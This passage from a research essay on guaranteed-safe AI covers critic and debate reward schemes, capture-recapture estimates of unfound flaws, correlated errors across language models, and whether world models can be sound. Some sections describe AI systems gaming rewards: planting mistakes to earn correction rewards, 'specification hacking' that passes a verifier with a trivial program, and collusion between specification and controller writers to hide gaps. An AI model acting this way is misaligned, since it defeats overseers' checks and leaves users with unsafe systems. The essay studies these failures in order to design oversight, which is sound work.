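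The full method didn't eliminate spoiled answers either. The share of answers the larger model spoiled rose from 2.68 to 4.58 percent, while the share it corrected rose from 2.78 to 13.54 percent. Part of the improvement came from a separate model that decided on a final answer after the exchange. Before Xu and colleagues added it, the trained model corrected 8.11 percent and spoiled 1.68 percent. This more cautious version might be preferable for a safety text, in which one spoiled line can invalidate the proof.

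The penalty for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of corrected answers from 3.48 to 5.09 percent. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more correct answers to wrong ones, apparently because the incentive to change answers had become too strong.

These rewards contain a version of the planting problem. A wrong answer that the model later corrects earns 1.0, but an answer that is right from the start earns 0.6. A model able to answer correctly the first time could therefore gain 0.4 by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues directed the training mainly at the second answer, so the model had little opportunity to learn this. Average first-answer accuracy fell from 39.2 to 37.9 percent in the smaller model and rose from 45.3 to 46.6 percent in the larger one, so there is no clear sign that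 the models learned to make mistakes first.

If a designer rewards the tank's author for improvements, and the author also learns from the reward for its first draft, the author should earn at least as much for a draft that was correct from the start as for a flawed one that it later improves. The designer can still reward the critic for the improvement, provided the author's penalty for the original flaw matches the critic's reward.

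### When opponents reveal more

The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that when a decision maker can base rewards only on the final decision, hiring two advocates for opposite causes can be better than hiring one person to investigate both sides.

Suppose, for example, that the tank's specification has a lower limit of 20 litres, and the owner is deciding whether to raise, lower or keep it. One search may show that the heater wears out faster in shallow water, which is a reason to raise the limit. Another may show that heating so much water wastes energy, which is a reason to lower it. Each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If both succeed, the reasons balance and the owner keeps the limit.

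An investigator who makes one of the searches causes a change half the time. If the investigator makes both, exactly one succeeds half the time, so the chance of a change is still one half. If the owner pays the same for any change, the second search costs the investigator another 1 and adds nothing to their average pay. Paying for keeping the limit is no better, since the investigator can earn that payment without searching.

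Setting different rewards for raising and lowering doesn't help either. Making both searches gives the same average reward as choosing one by coin toss, but takes twice the effort. At least one of the single searches must therefore give a higher average reward, net of effort, than making both.

Two advocates solve this. One earns money only if the owner raises the limit, and the other only if the owner lowers it. Each wins if its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. A payment just above 4 therefore makes both searches worthwhile. The second advocate also protects the owner from an investigator who finds both reasons and reports only one.

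The argument is less compelling when an adjudicator can confirm each piece of evidence, because the designer can then pay for the evidence itself. However, *Partisan Advocates*, published in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to payments that depend on the information provided and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones. This supports hiring two critics for a specification, one to look for bad outcomes that it permits and the other for good outcomes that it forbids. A single critic that earned the same for both would probably concentrate on whichever was easier to find.

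In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision maker can trust people who have a stake in the decision. The information in their model is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie about it. A decision maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competing parties. If the tank's owner knows that outlets can block and the author supplies no test of the outlet, the owner can assume the worst, and somebody who wants the model approved will then have to produce the test.

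An owner who has never thought of a blocked outlet can't draw this conclusion from silence. Competition between the author and critic helps here if their interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition as somebody wanting the truth known, whatever it is. A zero-sum reward meets this condition for the tank, because the critic gains if the model is wrong and the author gains if it is right. Under a shared reward, neither wants the owner to know about a blocked outlet, so the condition isn't met.

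An incentive to reveal a fact helps only if the author or the critic knows it. A zero-sum reward doesn't make a critic think of the valve, and the reward must still be large enough to make searching for it worthwhile.

### Debate between AI systems

Training AI systems as opponents to help people judge them goes back to AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two systems take turns arguing about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and one system's win is the other's loss. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that honest arguments win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

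In a debate about the tank, the critic might object that the outlet can block. The author replies that a filter upstream catches anything large enough to block it. The critic points out that the filter has a bypass, and the owner goes to look. The owner doesn't have to understand the whole world model, because each reply narrows the dispute until it depends on one fact the owner can check. Under the written rule for the tank, the critic must submit a complete report at the start and the author cannot reply, so debate might make some experiments on spare valves unnecessary.

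Debate works poorly when an argument has so many steps that neither side can find the flawed one. An honest critic may be fairly sure that a model with 200 assumptions is wrong somewhere without knowing where. If the critic has to name the faulty assumption, it will probably name the wrong one and lose.

Prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, is designed to avoid this. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability, so it can express doubt without pointing to a particular error. The prover can then dispute those probabilities. The theoretical guarantee requires, among other things, that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

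A long world model may well violate that requirement. If each of 200 independent assumptions has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it is 98 percent. An estimator would have to distinguish 99.5 percent from 99.99 percent for every assumption, which is hard to do for something like a valve that has never blocked. The requirement is easier to meet if the proof has enough slack to hold when one assumption is wrong. A second outlet in the tank would provide that slack.

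### The system that has to pass the specification

Besides the author and critic, another AI system may study the specification to write the controller. If it is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts its controller, it has a strong reason to find the easiest way to pass. It may therefore discover flaws that the critic misses, but nothing in its reward encourages it to report them.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs for 618 tasks, each with an English description and a formal specification. A program that passed the verifier earned 1, and one that compiled but didn't pass earned 0.1. The model earned nothing if it altered the specification or switched off the verification. Its average reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak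 of 0.581.

Tan then looked at the logged answers to five of those tasks and found what the thesis calls specification hacking. In one task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, and the verifier correctly accepted it. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model's program just called that function.

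Only the cowbell program would harm a user. The farm program gives the right answer, so it is mainly a problem for someone trying to teach the model to program. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from such shortcuts. When Tan repeated the training on tasks that another language model had rated as faithful to their descriptions and not too easy, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new tasks were harder and came from more varied sources, which probably explains part of the difference.

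The tank's missing lower limit allows the same kind of shortcut, a controller that leaves the outlet open permanently. Suppose the system that writes controllers earns 100 for one that passes. The shortcut costs 1 to write, so using it earns 99. If the system reports the missing limit, the owner adds it, and a proper controller then costs 20 to write. Reporting therefore earns 80 plus whatever the owner pays for the report, so that payment has to exceed 19. The payment has to be larger if the proper controller is harder to write. If the system has only a 60 percent chance of succeeding, for example, the payment has to exceed 59.

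This payment creates another opportunity for collusion. The specification's author could leave a gap on purpose and let the controller's writer report it, so the author's penalty has to match this payment as well. The two could also keep quiet about the gap. That saves them 19 if both can do their jobs properly, and the author is penalized only if a critic finds the gap. If a critic would find it 30 percent of the time, the penalty has to be above 63 to make keeping quiet unprofitable. An owner who has one AI company write both the specification and the controller should take this risk seriously.

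Showing the critic every controller that passes is simpler than rewarding reports. In Tan's experiment, the logged programs that passed were often very short, and the model's answers became increasingly repetitive. The tank's critic could therefore start with the shortest controllers. One that only keeps the outlet open leads almost directly to the missing lower limit, whether or not its writer wanted to reveal it. This approach works less well for the blocked outlet, because the original controller looks exactly as an honest one should, even though it depends on a valve that never fails.

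## Estimating which flaws remain unfound

Critics may stop reporting flaws in the tank's texts even though the model still has no variable for a blocked outlet. The owner then has to decide whether the lack of new reports justifies installing the controller. That depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with, how likely each search was to find it, and whether all the critics could have missed it for the same reason.

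### What a failed search is worth

A flaw exists with probability μ, and a search misses an existing flaw with probability 1 − q. After k independent searches have failed, the chance that the flaw exists is

μ(1 − q)ᵏ / (1 − μ + μ(1 − q)ᵏ).

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and every search missed it. The denominator adds the chance that the flaw doesn't exist. Using the earlier numbers for the tank, each of the two flaws starts with a 20 percent chance of existing.

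| Failed searches | Chance of a false bound (q = 0.5) | Chance of a missing valve fault (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 16 | below 0.001% | 10% |
| 41 | below 0.001% | 3% |

Three failed log searches are good evidence that the inflow bound is right. The same number of failed valve searches barely lowers the probability of a valve fault, and reducing it to 3 percent takes 41 failed searches, at a cost of 205.

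If the three log searches come from copies of one model that succeed or fail together, they count as one search, and the chance of a false bound is still 11 percent. The formula also underestimates the remaining risk if q is too high, which happens when a designer measures it on planted flaws that are easier to find than the real one. If there is a one in five chance that these critics are incapable of finding a valve fault, the chance of the fault stays above about 5 percent however many searches fail.

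### Counting from the overlap between critics

The overlap between two critics' reports gives a rough idea of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one critic finds 12 flaws in a factory's world model and another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second critic found half of the flaws that the first found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the critics found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of animal populations by trapping, marking and releasing animals, then trapping again to see how many are marked.

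With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. The estimate would be 7 unfound flaws if the critics had 5 flaws in common, and 2 if they had 7 in common.

The method also assumes that the two critics find the same flaws no more often than they would by chance. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easier for every critic to find. Suppose the model has 10 easy flaws, which each critic finds 90 percent of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each critic finds 10 flaws, and 8.2 of these are found by both. The method then gives an estimate of 0.4 unfound flaws, but about 8 remain, nearly all of them hard.

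Shared blind spots cause the same error, but the owner can't detect it from the critics' reports. If the factory model has 10 more flaws that neither critic can find, the critics still report 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The owner concludes that 4 remain, but the true number is 14.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the overlap between two critics' findings can give an owner a minimum for the number of flaws both missed, but not a maximum. The minimum is the number of flaws that only the first critic found, times the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found. Here that is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4. Sampling error aside, this minimum holds if the critics tend to find the same flaws. The overlap can't provide a maximum because it would be the same however many flaws there were that no critic could see.

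When critics specialize, the estimate is instead too high. If one runs a solver and the other reads logs, they will find hardly any of the same flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. Chang and Zhang recommend using the method only among critics with the same specialism. The designer also has to recognize when two reports describe the same flaw. Missing a match makes the estimate too high, and treating two different flaws as one makes it too low.

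If the designer rewards only the first critic to find each flaw, they never learn how much the critics' findings overlap, so they can't use that overlap to estimate which flaws remain unfound. Critics should therefore submit their reports before they see anyone else's, and the designer should record everyone who found each flaw, including those who get no reward.

Planted flaws give another estimate. If critics find 8 of 10 planted flaws along with 16 real ones, and the real flaws are equally hard to find, then the 16 are 80 percent of the real flaws, and the estimated total is again 20. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the critics' success rate runs from 44 to 97 percent, which gives a total between 16 and 36. If the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, this method also underestimates how many real flaws remain. The agreement between the two methods is only weak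 evidence that the total is 20, since neither would count a blocked outlet that the critics and the designer all failed to imagine.

Data on ordinary software show that overlap between runs can overstate how many flaws a critic has found. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, then had ten language models search the code as it stood before the fixes. On average, 57 percent of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also turned up in another run. By the capture-recapture calculation, each run should therefore have found about 57 percent of all the bugs, but it found only 7.6 percent of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some findings were wrong and the maintainers' fixes aren't a complete list of bugs, but the overlap still made the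 model look several times more thorough than it was.

### The chance that something new turns up

The owner can estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, rather than count the remaining flaws. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found that this chance is roughly s/n, where n is the number of observations and s is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

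Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzing (testing a program on generated inputs) by treating the program's behaviours as an ecologist treats species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if the fuzzer has found no errors, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error, because an unseen error would itself be a new behaviour.

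The tank's owner could sort 1,000 logged days by what happened, such as heavy rain, a pump restart or cleaning. If four kinds of day occurred exactly once, the chance that tomorrow will be of a new kind is about 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percent. The chance that tomorrow will break the model in a new way should be no higher. This estimate assumes that tomorrow resembles the logged days, so it will be too low if the owner has just installed a new controller or if the log covers only the summer.

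*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) explains that a figure calculated from a fuzzer's results describes the fuzzer's inputs, while one calculated from user reports describes what users will encounter. Likewise, if the owner applies s/n to critics' searches, the result is the chance that another search finds something new. That chance can be close to zero even if the real outlet blocks every 500 days.

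The estimate s/n, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, 20 bugs were equally common and users filed 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true value averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of samples. An owner with a single log should therefore add a margin to the estimate.

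Another approach is to plot the number of flaws found over time and extend the curve. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and many curves don't level off. In old bounty programmes, discovery slows but continues. Paina and colleagues extended the curve of maintainers' fixes and estimated that the 2,457 bugs would grow to between 5,200 and 5,900 within five years and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. They also found that the models' findings fit a pattern with a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones. If critics of world models behave the same way, it may be more useful to estimate the chance of encountering a new flaw than the total number of flaws.

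### How often models make the same mistakes

All these estimates get worse when critics share blind spots, and language models share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

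Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation ρ of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives about 1.4 for these three. In the same test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other (0.42 and 0.40).

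If three critics of the tank's log are equivalent to 1.4 independent searches, the chance that the bound is false after all three find no flaw is about 9 percent, rather than the 3 percent that three independent searches would give. The conversion is rough because judging answers is a different task from finding flaws, and Hossain and colleagues designed this kind of count to describe statistical precision.

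AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated, which matters for critics that bet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Some shared mistakes come from habits that would be dangerous in a world model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer, and judged four of the cases to be genuine errors. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. In *ClinEdge* (2026), all seven medical systems missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray, and none expressed doubt about any case it got wrong.

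*PROBE* measures missed bugs directly. When none of nine Luna runs had found a bug that maintainers fixed, another model found it only 5 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when all nine had found it. Missing cases for inputs that the program should support made up 18 percent of the maintainers' fixes but only about 8 percent of the models' findings. These bugs are similar to the tank's missing valve fault. The models did relatively well on wrong arithmetic, which is closer to a false bound.

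### Choosing several critics

Using a second critic from another company is therefore not enough to get an independent opinion. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models. When they added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A weak critic will miss more flaws, but it may occasionally find one that all the strong critics miss.

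Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models for a team. They measured how similar 38 models were by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts, because texts with similar patterns compress better together. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess joint failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of it. They haven't yet tested whether a team chosen this way performs better.

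The designer should also act on any critic's confirmed report instead of taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which model that was. A reward scheme has an adjudicator for this purpose, so a lone critic with good evidence can prevail. (With multiple-choice questions, some of those lone right answers may have been lucky guesses, which is much less likely when a critic has to produce a counterexample.)

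Chang and Zhang also give a limit on how many new flaws another critic of the same kind can add. In the factory model, 10 flaws were found by only one of the two critics, so a third, interchangeable critic should add at most 10/2 = 5 on average. The limit doesn't apply to a different kind of critic. Giving critics different information may also help, such as the inflow log for one and the maintenance records for another.

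According to Chang and Zhang, only a random check of what critics didn't report can show how much they missed, unless one makes assumptions about the critics. For example, an engineer could check 60 lines chosen at random from 600 that no critic has reported. Even if the engineer found no flaw, the 600 lines could still include nearly 30 faulty ones, at 95 percent confidence. An effect missing from the model isn't on any line, so the engineer should also draw parts from the plant's inventory and check whether the model covers each way they can fail.

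### From remaining flaws to a safety claim

The safety claim has to include the remaining risk, for example through the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where n is the number of steps and ε is the maximum chance of an error in the model at each step. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of no model error over 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. At one step a minute, the tank reaches 1,000 steps in less than 17 hours.

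The formula works if ε is an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step after any error-free run of earlier steps. An average error rate over many tanks isn't enough. If every tank had exactly one error at a random point in its first 1,000 steps, the average would be 0.001 a step, but no tank would complete those steps without an error.

A 99 percent guarantee for a year of one-minute steps needs an ε of about 1 in 52 million. The owner would need about 300 years of logs with no model errors to support that ε from logs alone at 95 percent confidence. A manufacturer with a thousand independent tanks could collect that much data in under four months.

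Critics' searches can help estimate flaws that rarely appear in logs. After three failed searches, the chance that the model is missing a valve fault is 18 percent. If the fault exists and blocks the outlet once every 500 days on average, the chance of a blockage within a year is about 52 percent. The proof ignores a roughly 9 percent chance of a blockage within a year from this flaw alone. This estimate depends on the guesses for μ and q, but it is better than a safety claim that leaves out the risk.

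None of this covers flaws in the specification, such as the missing lower limit, so the owner needs a separate estimate for those.

### Can a world model be sound enough?

A world model is sound if everything it claims is true, even if its claims are vague. The main dispute about the guaranteed-safe design is whether anyone can write a sound model of a complicated environment.

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this covered only errors in the program. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. He expects, at best, guarantees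 about rough approximations over short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on software testing, supports using formal methods alongside current practice but doubts that models of open-ended settings can be both sound and useful. He thinks monitors are a good idea, but that needing them means there is no real guarantee. Another sceptic, who broadly agrees with him, asks how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology.

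Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For the virus, she suggests rejecting it if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. She accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and doesn't suit chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

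Both sides expect the method to fail for open-ended conversation, and they disagree mainly about how far it extends beyond simple machines. That depends on whether the precautions a sound model requires are practical. In the tank example, a model that allows for a blocked outlet is sound on that point, but it requires the owner to install a second outlet. An equivalent precaution may be practical in a power grid. For a system that talks to people, a model that allows for every possible human reaction may rule out every useful action.

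Critics could provide evidence on this. A designer could let several different critics attack a model of a real plant, widen the model after each confirmed flaw, and record whether the verifier can still approve a useful controller. If it still could after many rounds, Ammann's case would be stronger for plants of that kind. If each correction left no controller that the verifier could approve, the sceptics' case would be stronger. Critics can prove a model unsound with a single counterexample, but they cannot prove it sound by failing to find one. Success with a water tank would also be little evidence that the approach works for human psychology.

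### A stopping rule for the tank

Another search is worth ordering if the chance that the flaw exists, times q, times W, is greater than the cost c. If learning of either flaw is worth 1,000 to the owner, a log search is worth its cost until the chance of a false bound falls below 0.2 percent, which happens after seven failed searches. A valve search is worth its cost until the chance of the fault falls below 10 percent, which happens after 16.

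1. Count a search only if the critic still finds planted flaws of the same kind about as often as the assumed q. Count copies of one model as a single search unless tests show that they miss different flaws.
2. Stop the log searches after seven failures and the valve searches after 16.
3. If a critic finds a flaw, correct the text and start both counts again.
4. Before installing the controller, have an engineer go through every part of the plant and ask what happens if it sticks, blocks or gives a false reading. The tank has few enough parts to check them all.
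5. State the remaining risk and the period it covers in the safety claim.

At the second step, the owner stops looking for the valve fault while there is still a 10 percent chance that it exists. If the fault would cause one blockage every 500 days, the chance of a blockage is about 0.6 percent in the next 30 days and about 5 percent in the next year. Issuing a new 30-day claim every month doesn't reduce the yearly risk unless the owner learns something in the meantime. A seventeenth search isn't worth doing, but adding a second outlet may be, because it protects the room even if no one finds the fault.
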